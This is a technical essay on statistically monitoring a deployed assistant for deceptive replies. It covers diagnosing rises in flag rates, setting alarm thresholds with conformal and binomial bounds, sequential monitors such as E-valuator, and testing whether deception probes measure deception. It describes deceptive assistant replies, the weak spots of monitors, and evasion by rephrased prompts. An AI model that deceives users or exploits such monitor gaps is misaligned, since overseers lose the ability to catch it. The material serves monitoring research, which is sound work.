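A third version of the monitor gives more weight to the states that matter for a particular purpose. In a small loan example, the model was wrong about who applied and what happened after a loan was granted, but right about each group's chance of getting one. The ordinary monitor detected the errors and the weighted one did not, which is the desired result for someone checking only whether the two groups are treated equally. However, the weighted monitor's intervals narrowed more slowly.

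These experiments used simulated systems whose states are fully visible, not language models. A natural use with the assistant would be to compare last month's recalibrated probe with a new one by scoring both against human labels. The comparison could go only as fast as people read and labelled replies, and most of those replies would be honest.

### What caused the change

An alarm shows that the flag rate has risen but does not identify the cause. Customers may be asking different questions, the operator may have edited the assistant's instructions, somebody may have updated the judge, the servers may have a fault, or the model itself may have changed. More flags would narrow the interval around the new rate but would not distinguish between these causes.

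When a CUSUM raises an alarm, the last reply at which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began. The operator can compare it with a log of updates to look for a possible cause. The flag rate at the alarm tends to overestimate the new level, because the alarm sounds when flags happen to be frequent. For example, an alarm after four flags in 30 replies gives a rate of 13% even if the true rate is 6%. The operator should estimate the new level from later replies or use a confidence sequence, which remains valid at the moment of the alarm.

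The operator tests the causes by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose the flag rate was 2% in March and is 6% today. The operator kept March's replies and can still run March's judge, so it can compare all four combinations of replies and judge, with 2,000 replies in each.

| Customers' messages | Assistant | Judge | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | March | March | 2% |
| March | Today's | March | 3% |
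| Today's | Today's | March | 4% |
| Today's | Today's | Today's | 6% |

The second row comes from replaying March's messages through today's assistant. The messages and the judge are the same, so the extra point is due to the assistant. If the judge flagged both replies for 20 prompts, the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.2 to 1.8 points. Today's messages add another point, but they can't be paired with March's, so the interval is wider, from −0.1 to 2.1, and includes zero. Changing the judge adds two points. Both judges read the same replies, so their results can be paired, and if both flagged 75 of those replies, the interval is 1.3 to 2.7. These intervals treat replies as independent and would be wider if flags cluster in conversations.

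The order of the rows can affect the answer. Suppose today's judge flags only 2.2% of March's replies. It then adds two points to today's rate but only 0.2 points to March's, perhaps because it flags a phrase that only today's assistant uses. Neither the judge update nor the assistant update then explains the rise by itself.

Rescoring old replies with the current judge is the easiest of these checks and should usually come first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* found that even an unchanged judge can reverse many individual verdicts, so the operator should also rerun the old judge on the same replies. If the judge has changed, human labels can show which version is more accurate. GLIDE can track a rate corrected with new labels each week, using prediction-powered inference inside a confidence sequence. The operator must set the judge's weight using only data from earlier weeks, because choosing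 it from the same week's labels would invalidate the confidence sequence's guarantee.

A change in the mix of topics can raise the overall flag rate even if the rate within each topic stays the same. If the judge flags 5% of replies about refunds and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 2% when a quarter of replies concern refunds and 3.4% when three fifths do. Hait distinguishes the mix that defines the target from the mix in the data. The operator would therefore multiply each topic's current flag rate by its share of March's traffic and add the results, which brings the total back to 2%. This corrects only for differences in traffic that the topics capture. If refund customers have become more hostile, the rate within that topic will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

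Replaying fixed prompts through the assistant removes the effect of changes in traffic, but replays can differ from real conversations. A customer's third message responds to the assistant's second reply, and today's assistant might have written a different reply. Replaying only the final turn, as OpenAI did when comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, keeps the earlier conversation fixed but can't reveal problems that build up over several turns. OpenAI also found that deception rates in regenerated replies differed from those in production, so a replay in September should be compared with a replay from March produced under the same conditions.

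The choice of prompts can also make a change in a model's usual answer look like a loss of ability. Suppose every replayed question asks whether an item is returnable, the right answer is always yes, and accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. The assistant may have lost the ability to apply the returns policy, or it may never have applied the policy and only switched its usual answer from yes to no. Adding an equal number of questions whose right answer is no would distinguish these explanations. If only the usual answer changed, accuracy on the new questions would rise by about as much as accuracy on the old ones fell.

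*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether an update made answers better, worse or about the same, within a margin set in advance. Both versions answer the same prompts, and people label one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right and 0 otherwise, so prompts with identical answers need no label. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

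The method also uses a judge to choose which prompts to label. Zhou and colleagues show that labelling only the prompts on which the judge is unsure can slow the decision down. Each label's influence is divided by the prompt's chance of selection, so a surprise on a rarely chosen prompt would have a very large effect. The bets have to stay small enough to withstand such a surprise, even if it never happens. In simulations, the usual design for reducing variance needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues' design avoids this by keeping each prompt's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

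A replay can miss a fault that affects only some servers. Suppose 5% of requests reach faulty servers, where the judge flags 40% of replies, while the rate on the other servers stays at 2%. The overall rate rises to 3.9%, but a replay on a healthy server shows no change. The operator should record which server and software version produced each reply, compare flag rates between them, and send the same replay prompts to every group of servers.

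A more sensitive check is to recompute the log-probabilities of old replies and compare them with the values saved when the assistant wrote them. Because the text is fixed, traffic, the judge and random sampling can't affect the comparison. Small differences are normal, so the operator needs to know how much the values vary between repeated runs on a healthy system. A larger shift means that the weights or the way the servers run them have changed. The operator can then run the original weights on a trusted server to tell a new model from a fault. A company that rents the model usually can't do this and has to ask the provider whether the weights or the servers changed.

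## Setting an alarm threshold with a stated error rate

A warning that the weekly flag rate has risen comes after customers have received the replies. A monitor meant to stop a bad reply while the assistant is still writing it can use only that reply's scores.

Suppose a probe scores the assistant's text for deception after every sentence. After each score, the monitor either stops the reply or lets it continue, based only on the text so far. The simplest rule is to stop the reply the first time a score exceeds a threshold $c$. The operator wants to choose $c$ so that the monitor rarely stops a safe reply, which here means an honest one.

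### Counting false alarms per reply

False alarms accumulate over the sentences of a reply, as they do over repeated weekly tests. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop 18% of safe twenty-sentence replies and 39% of safe fifty-sentence replies. Scores within a reply are usually correlated, so the real figures are probably lower, but the operator can't calculate them from the per-sentence rate alone.

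Customers experience the rate per reply, which is the chance that at least one score in a safe reply exceeds $c$. That happens exactly when the reply's highest score exceeds $c$, so the operator can represent each labelled reply by its highest score and ignore the correlation between sentences.

Recalibrating the scores into probabilities doesn't control the false-alarm rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a perfectly calibrated score for the chance that an agent's run will succeed. The score is 0.005 for 99% of runs and 0.5 for the rest. Out of 100,000 runs, 995 succeed: 495 with the low score and 500 with the high one. A monitor that stops every run with at most a 1% chance of success stops 495 of the 995 successful runs, so its false-alarm rate is about 50%.

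### Controlling the rate on average

Suppose readers have labelled 199 safe replies, drawn at random from current traffic with one per conversation, and the operator will accept a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator takes the highest score in each reply and sets $c$ at the tenth-largest of these 199 values, so nine labelled replies would cause false alarms. A new safe reply can exceed $c$ only if it ranks in the top ten of all 200 replies. If the new reply is exchangeable with the labelled ones, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

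In general, a threshold with $k$ false alarms among $n$ labelled safe replies is acceptable for a target $\epsilon$ if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon.$$

This rule is a case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for a wide range of losses. The loss could be the share of a safe reply that the customer doesn't see because the monitor stopped it. It must have a maximum $B$, and it must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. For false alarms, a higher threshold is more cautious because the monitor stops fewer replies. If $L_i(c)$ is the loss on labelled reply $i$, the operator chooses the lowest $c$ for which

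$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(c)+B\right)\le\epsilon.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Imagine someone who already knows the new reply's loss at every threshold. This person picks the lowest threshold $c'$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ replies is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Since the replies are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $c'$ is therefore their average, which is at most $\epsilon$.
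3. The operator doesn't know the new loss and puts the maximum, $B$, in its place. This can only make the chosen threshold $c$ higher than $c'$. A higher threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at $c$ is also at most $\epsilon$.

The third step fails for some reasonable losses. Suppose the loss is the time a customer wastes reading a reply before the monitor wrongly stops it. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 might move the false alarm from the second sentence to the twentieth, which increases the loss, and the false alarm might not disappear until the threshold reaches 0.9. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the monotone condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target.

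Their remedy is to assign each threshold the largest loss that the reply would have at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold needlessly conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting the average loss instead of each reply's loss. Adjusting the average is less conservative for individual replies, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large labelled set.

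The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible labelled sets as well as new replies, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. The operator has only one labelled set and applies its threshold to every reply. With 199 labelled replies and continuous scores, the true false-alarm rate would be about 2.4% to 8.4% for 95% of labelled sets, and above 5% for 46% of them. For the 1,980 honest replies in a week, that is about 48 to 166 false alarms.

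### Controlling the rate with a stated probability

An operator may want more assurance about the specific threshold in use. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers this through an upper confidence bound. The operator uses the labelled replies to compute a 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at each candidate threshold, then picks the lowest threshold for which the bound meets the target at that threshold and every higher one.

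For yes-or-no outcomes such as false alarms, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson limit. For a 5% target, it allows $k$ false alarms if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{199}{j}0.05^j\,0.95^{199-j}\le 0.05.$$

The sum is 2.7% for $k=4$ and 6.4% for $k=5$, so the method allows four false alarms.

The method doesn't need the usual correction for testing many thresholds because the true false-alarm rate cannot increase as the threshold rises. Let $c^*$ be the threshold at which the true rate is exactly 5%. The operator makes an error only by choosing a threshold below $c^*$, which the rule allows only if $c^*$ also passes the test. With 199 replies, $c^*$ passes only if it produces four or fewer false alarms, which has a probability of 2.7%.

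The table compares this with conformal risk control and with two other bounds that Bates and colleagues discuss. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is slightly too cautious for yes-or-no outcomes. The simple Hoeffding bound is so loose that a 5% target would require 600 safe replies even if none caused a false alarm.

| Method | False alarms allowed among 199 | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
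|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Exact binomial bound | 4 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 3 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | No threshold passes | – | – |

The cost of the extra assurance is a higher threshold, which lets through more deceptive replies.

A 5% target is also too lenient for a rare property. In the running case, it would allow about 99 false alarms a week, when only 20 replies are deceptive. A 0.1% target would allow about two, but needs a much larger labelled set. Even if no labelled reply causes a false alarm, conformal risk control requires $1/(n+1)\le 0.001$, so $n$ must be at least 999. The binomial method needs 2,995, in line with the $3/n$ rule for samples with no false alarms.

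| Target | Safe replies needed for control on average | Safe replies needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the minimum number of replies, the threshold is the highest score in the labelled set. If a reader mislabels even one blatant lie as honest, the threshold could rise far enough to make the monitor useless.

### Using the whole sequence of scores

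A rule based on the highest score doesn't use the other sentences' scores, though ten mildly suspicious sentences may be stronger evidence than one very suspicious one. Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator to combine the scores. They apply it to agents, where a verifier model scores each action and a label records whether the run succeeded. In this setting, a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

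E-valuator compares how likely the scores so far, $s_1,\ldots,s_t$, would be in failing and in successful runs:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1,\ldots,s_t)}.$$

Suppose the verifier gives low scores to 60% of actions in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, independently at each step. A low score triples the likelihood ratio of failure to success, and a high score multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The sequence low, low, high, low, low gives ratios of 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5. If these probabilities are exact, the ratio is an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. By Ville's inequality, stopping a run when the ratio reaches 20 limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, however long they are.

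In practice, nobody knows the two densities, and successive scores depend on each other. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train a classifier for each step to estimate $g_t$, the probability of success given the scores so far. If a share $\pi$ of the labelled runs succeeded, Bayes' rule turns this estimate into a density ratio:

$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 80% of labelled runs succeeded and the classifier now gives a 50% chance of success, the ratio is $1\times4$, or 4.

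Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee the 5% limit when the ratio is an estimate. Suppose low scores make up 30% of a successful run rather than the estimated 20%. The expected multiplier in a successful run is then $0.3\times3+0.7\times0.5$, or 1.25, instead of 1. After ten actions, the expected ratio is $1.25^{10}$, or about 9.3. The reasoning behind the inequality then only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $9.3/20$, or 47%, over those ten actions.

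To restore control, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from data. They split the labelled runs into two parts, train the classifiers on one, and compute the highest ratio in each successful run in the other part. They then apply the exact binomial method to these ratios, so 199 successful runs would again allow four false alarms. The guarantee holds however poor the density estimates are, though poor estimates will usually make the monitor miss more failing runs. Unlike the guarantee from exact densities, it can fail if the labelled runs happen to be unrepresentative.

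Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using three agents. On HotpotQA, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying the binomial method directly to the verifier's scores stopped 36% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones, less than a third of the target rate. One possible reason is that the verifier wrote its probabilities as text, so many runs may have had the same round number as their worst score. Moving the threshold past such a number changes the false-alarm rate sharply.

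### Comparing simple and complex monitors

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether this extra machinery is worth having. They compared four monitors:

- **CRC** applies one threshold, chosen by conformal risk control.
- **UCB** applies one threshold, chosen with the Hoeffding–Bentkus upper confidence bound.
- **E-valuator-anytime** stops when the estimated density ratio reaches one divided by the target, as Ville's inequality would allow for exact densities.
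- **E-valuator-PAC** sets the threshold for the ratio from separate labelled data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

Each monitor received the same scores and labelled data. The scores measured safety, so CRC and UCB raised an alarm when a score fell below the threshold.

| Responses | Length of a step | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | One step of reasoning | A verifier trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning |
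| Anthropic Red Teaming, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies | One turn of the conversation | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| FineHarm, a set of single replies | One token | A small model trained to detect harm token by token |

On the mathematics problems, an incorrect solution counted as an unsafe response. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, according to another model that compared their final answers with the correct ones. The monitors kept their false-alarm rates within the target, except that E-valuator-anytime exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. Schirmer and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but this is the variant that loses its guarantee when it has to estimate the densities.

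E-valuator-anytime also had the highest power, meaning sensitivity to unsafe responses, at low targets. The comparison isn't fair where it raised more false alarms than allowed. E-valuator-PAC and UCB had similar power. CRC had more power than UCB because its threshold is less conservative.

CRC and UCB stopped incorrect solutions about halfway through, earlier on average than the E-valuator monitors. However, Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay only for incorrect solutions that a monitor caught, which can make a better monitor look slower. Suppose one monitor catches five errors, each 20% of the way through, and a second catches the same five just as early and three more at 80%. The second monitor's average delay is 42.5%, compared with 20% for the first, although it was never slower on the same solution.

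Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order on MATH. With a 30% target, E-valuator stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, and the alternatives took at least 6.8. They used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a different verifier, and they counted steps, while Schirmer and colleagues used the fraction of the response completed. So I would not assume that either kind of monitor is faster on new traffic. A single threshold is easier to set up, and an operator can test whether E-valuator improves on it.

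The quality of the signal made a larger difference than the choice of monitor. Power was close to 1 on FineHarm, with a detector trained for that task, but stayed below 0.8 on the red-teaming conversations, with Llama Guard. Because these datasets also differ in other ways, a better test is to change the signal and keep the responses the same. Schirmer and colleagues did this on Mistral's solutions by replacing the trained verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, power fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for stopping 30% of solutions at random.

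### What the false-alarm guarantee leaves out

**Missed cases.** A false-alarm guarantee does not limit how many deceptive replies get through, since a monitor that never stops anything has no false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues show how to control missed cases by applying the same methods to labelled unsafe responses. With 49 labelled deceptive replies and a 10% target, conformal risk control allows the monitor to miss at most four of them, because $(4+1)/(49+1)$ is 10%. In the running case, finding 49 deceptive replies would take about two and a half weeks even if people read all the traffic.

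A single threshold may not meet both targets. If keeping false alarms low requires a threshold of at least 0.9, and catching enough deceptive replies requires one of at most 0.7, the operator has to relax a target or find a better signal. When Schirmer and colleagues set low targets for missed errors on MATH, false-alarm rates were correspondingly high.

Schirmer and colleagues say that E-valuator can control only false alarms, while Sadhuka and colleagues say that swapping the two hypotheses would control misses. The swapped test would collect evidence that a run will succeed and limit how often it clears a failing one. But a run would be treated as suspect until the test cleared it, so the test wouldn't flag failing runs early.

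A false-alarm rate of 5% overall can be much higher for some groups. For example, it could be 2% for most customers and 32% for the tenth who write in Spanish. The operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but this requires enough labelled replies from each. If a tenth of the 199 safe replies are in Spanish, there are only about 20. That is barely enough to keep the group's false-alarm rate to 5% on average, and 95% confidence would require 59.

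A change in reply length is enough to break exchangeability, even if the scores for individual sentences look the same. If sentence errors are independent and replies become twice as long, a false-alarm rate of 5% per reply rises to nearly 10%. Collecting new labels and resetting the threshold would correct this, but only for traffic like the new sample.

If the monitor stops a reply, the customer may rephrase the question until the alarm doesn't go off, and can then reuse that wording. Deceptive replies to that wording may score much lower than those in the labelled set, so the monitor would miss a larger share of them than the guaranteed maximum.

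### Keeping a guarantee while the model changes

If the operator learns soon after each reply whether it was acceptable, the monitor can adjust its threshold as the traffic changes. Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a method for this kind of feedback in *Conformal Selective Acting*. In their example, a hospital updates its question-answering model every week, and a contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines.

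This limit applies to the share of released answers that fail, not to the false-alarm rate, so a monitor could meet it while withholding many good answers.

The method tests a fixed set of thresholds (15 in the experiments) and keeps an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, for each. The null hypothesis is that the answers the threshold would release fail at a rate of at least the limit $\alpha$. The method multiplies the evidence by $1+\lambda\alpha$ when such an answer passes the check and by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ when it fails. The bet $\lambda$ depends only on earlier results. The method certifies a threshold once the evidence is strong enough, and uses the most permissive certified threshold. It releases nothing until it has certified one.

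The guarantee depends on four main assumptions.

- The operator fixes the model and the score before seeing the result of the current check.
- Loosening the threshold never reduces the failure rate among the answers it would release. Khosravi and Huo calibrate the score on separate data to achieve this, but a later update to the model could undo it.
- A threshold that is safe stays safe. If the operator doubts this, a second version of the method discards all certificates at planned times and starts again. Khosravi and Huo put the cost of each restart at roughly 100 to 400 answers.
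- A deterministic check gives a verdict on every answer, including those that the monitor withholds. Another version checks a random subset but takes longer to certify a threshold.

Under these assumptions, there is a stated probability that the failure rate among released answers always stays below $\alpha$ plus a margin. The margin is widest at the start and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers released. If the failure rate drifts within a period, the bound must also allow for the drift.

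Khosravi and Huo replayed questions from eight specialist benchmarks in 480 simulated streams, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. It also stayed within the limit in five live tests on four base models, which they updated between rounds of questions. The method released at least half of the answers at each test's main limit. However, they extended the live results to 20 repetitions by shuffling the recorded rounds. Shuffling mixes answers from early and late versions of a model, so it probably makes drift easier to handle.

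The harder tests used adversarial question orders in 16 set-ups. The method never exceeded the limit, but it released no answers in nine of the 16. The abstract's claim that the method avoids such refusal in every setting is wrong for these tests. Refusing is safer than releasing too many bad answers, but a hospital would have no working assistant while the method refused.

Low limits are also hard to certify. With 15 thresholds and an error allowance $\delta$ of 5%, the basic version certifies a threshold when its evidence reaches 600. Under the paper's betting rule, this takes about 106 passes in a row for a limit of 20%, and about 2,300 for a limit of 5%. In the running case, only 1% of replies are deceptive, so the assistant would meet even a 5% limit without a monitor. A more useful limit of 0.5% would take about 250,000 passes in a row, or more than two years of traffic. The largest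 bet that the paper allows would reduce this to about 2,500. Labels collected before deployment can supply some of this evidence, but people would have to judge the replies because no deterministic check for deception exists. Judging 2,500 replies at 300 a week would take more than eight weeks.

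## Checking whether a probe score measures the state it is named after

A threshold set on labelled safe replies limits false alarms no matter what the score measures. If the assistant's probe detected hedging instead of deception, the monitor could still keep false alarms to 5% of honest replies, and the operator would discover the mistake only through the deceptive replies the monitor missed. To find out what a probe measures, the operator has to check how the engineers trained it and what else could produce the same scores.

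### What a trained probe shows

A linear probe is usually a logistic regression. The engineers run the language model on each labelled reply and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last token. This gives a vector $h$ with $d$ entries (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model, several thousand in large models). The label $y$ is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one. The probe's score is $s=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$, and training adjusts the $d+1$ numbers in $w$ and $b$ to minimise

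$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[y_i\ln s_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\right],$$

usually with a small penalty on large weights. The language model itself doesn't change.

High accuracy on the training examples is very weak evidence that the probe measures the intended state. With 400 labelled replies and 768 entries per vector, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The engineers therefore need to test the probe on conversations they left out of training.

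Good accuracy on those conversations shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a linear function of the activations predicts the label. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can recover the word "refund" from the activations even if no later step in the network depends on it.

A probe can perform well on labelled examples without measuring the state it is named after. If most of the deceptive examples concern refunds and most of the honest ones concern deliveries, a probe can separate them by detecting refunds, and held-out examples with the same imbalance won't reveal this. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a preprint, cites a real case. Deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 but sometimes responded to deception as a topic rather than to deceptive intent.

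### Four ways to be wrong

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar results, and it distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples in the table apply these failures to the assistant's probe.

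| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The AUROC comes from 40 test replies, or from the best of 30 layers | An interval, and a correction for the number of tests |
| Poor fit | No linear function of the activations separates deceptive replies well | Reporting how well the best probe does, and trying more flexible ones |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Probes for hedging and for deception get the same results on the labelled set | Examples or interventions that separate the explanations |
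| The measured quantity is not the one claimed | The probe predicts labels, but the operator reports that the model intends to deceive | Comparisons with systems and signals that lack the claimed state |

An interval reflects only estimation error. Suppose every deceptive reply in the labelled set hedges and none of the honest ones do. A hedging probe and a deception probe would both have a perfect AUROC, and more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around it. In the week's traffic, perhaps 5 of the 20 deceptive replies hedge, along with 300 of the 1,980 honest ones. The hedging probe would flag 305 replies, and 5 of them would be deceptive.

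### Comparison with random networks

The paper's equivalent of the dead salmon is BERT, an older language model from Google, with all its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence. Some components of the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

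The researchers found these correlations because they deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. But a probe can do well on a random network even after such a correction. "Wonderful" and "awful" enter the network as different vectors, and random layers change the vectors but leave them different, so the probe can learn which words go with which label.

A better baseline than guessing is therefore the accuracy of the same kind of probe on random networks. The researchers create $B$ random copies of the architecture, train a probe on each, and compute

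$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that do at least as well as the real network}}{B+1}.$$

If training had made no difference, the real network's accuracy would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, by the same argument used for conformal alarm thresholds. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 random copies and 0.0099 with 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test, with 100 random copies each time, to three properties that probes can apparently read.

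- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places.** Here the model was Pythia-160M, and the random copies kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the random copies was clear.

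These results show that a probe can get much of the information about sentiment from the words alone, without using anything the model learned. The trained BERT may still contain information about sentiment. If the assistant's deception probe did no better than a probe on a random network, its scores would be no evidence of an internal state, and a simple text classifier might work just as well.

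Beating the random networks is a fairly weak test, though, because a trained model represents topic, tone and whether a passage is fiction, and a probe that detects any of these could pass. Comparing the probe with one trained on shuffled labels is an even weaker test, because any real difference between the two groups of replies is enough to pass it. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible baseline, but these are useless for an ordinary linear probe, because retraining the probe undoes the rotation and its accuracy stays the same.

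### Controlling for a specific rival

When the operator can name and measure a rival explanation, partial correlation shows how much of the signal remains without it. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the probe score and the property of interest, and $z$ is the rival, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the probe score correlates at 0.5 with human ratings of deception and at 0.6 with hedging, and the ratings correlate at 0.7 with hedging. Controlling for hedging, the partial correlation between the score and the ratings is $(0.5-0.42)/0.57$, or 0.14. Hedging accounts for most of the apparent relation between the probe score and deception.

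Carmichael used this method to test whether probes measure anything beyond the model's output confidence. The probes predicted token loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next in a Wikipedia article. The controls were the probability of the model's most likely token and the activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector. With two controls, the calculation replaces all values by their ranks, uses regression to predict the ranks of the probe score and the loss from those of the controls, and correlates the parts of the two ranks that the regressions leave unexplained.

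| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Confidence and activation norm | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Confidence, activation norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |

Confidence accounts for almost all of the first drop. Across 14 models, the two standard controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A raw correlation between a probe's score and a model's errors can therefore greatly overstate how much information the activations add beyond the output probabilities.

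The correlation that remains also depends on which controls are used. Adding the entropy of the next-token probabilities cuts the remaining correlation for Qwen by more than half, to 0.103. This is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection, although Carmichael chose that limit for the version with two controls. A curved relation between confidence and loss doesn't explain the remaining signal. The correlation for GPT-2 was 0.319 when the control was a small neural network's prediction of the loss from confidence and norm.

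Partial correlation can remove too little or too much. If the operator measures hedging by counting words like "perhaps", the probe score may still reflect hedges that the count misses. But if the assistant hedges because it is deceiving the customer, controlling for hedging removes part of the signal that the operator wants. Reporting the correlation with and without each control is safest.

**The final-layer control.** A model computes its output probabilities from the activations of its final layer, which may contain useful information that the top probability and the entropy don't capture. Carmichael therefore trained a small neural network to predict the loss from these activations, and added its prediction to the controls. For GPT-2, this reduced the correlation at the eighth of twelve layers from 0.288 to 0.140, so about half of the remaining signal was available in the final layer.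 A better predictor might recover more, although making this one up to eight times as wide made no difference in a test on Qwen 2.5 7B.

The practical benefit of the remaining signal is less clear. The abstract claims that, at a flag rate of 20%, a probe trained on Wikipedia text catches about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses on question-answering tasks. But even a random ranking would catch some of these errors, because it would flag different cases than confidence monitoring does.

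Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answered 40% of a set of medical questions wrongly. Flagging the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence would catch 20% of the errors if confidence were useless and 50% if it were perfect. Flagging a random 20% of answers would catch a fifth of the errors that confidence missed, or 10% to 16% of all errors. The probe caught 13.4%, which is within that range. Carmichael acknowledges that the study has no random baseline for these tasks. It does have one for ordinary text, where the GPT-2 probe caught 14.9% of errors that confidence missed, compared with 13.0% for a random ranking.

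The signal can also be much weaker in one model than in another. The correlation after the two standard controls was 0.286 for Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, it fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, although the model's predictions had improved. So an operator who replaces the assistant's model needs to retrain the probe and repeat these checks.

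### Precise estimates from too little data

Probe training starts from random values, so researchers often repeat it with several random seeds and report how much the result varies. Low variation can falsely reassure them. Carmichael trained probes on different numbers of tokens for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activation vectors have 896 entries. The partial correlation stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 with 150 to 450 tokens per entry, but rose to 0.215 with 600 and 0.248 with 1,000.

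At 150 tokens per entry, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.005. An interval computed from the seven seeds would have extended about 0.005 on either side of the estimate, far too narrow to include the later values. All seven probes were trained on the same data, so the shortage of data affected all of them.

The variation between seeds doesn't measure how much a result depends on the choice of data. Twenty seeds for GPT-2 gave a 95% interval of 0.2817 to 0.2827. Carmichael resampled whole documents instead, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and got an interval of 0.215 to 0.270.

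The assistant's operator should resample whole conversations and retrain the probe on each sample. The operator should also train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the labelled set. If performance is still rising at the full set, the probe needs more labels, and poor performance doesn't show that the activations lack the information.

### Probes compared with output confidence

A partial correlation above zero doesn't mean that the probe is the better monitor. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and compared how well a probe and the average probability of the answer's tokens detected wrong answers.

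| Model | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

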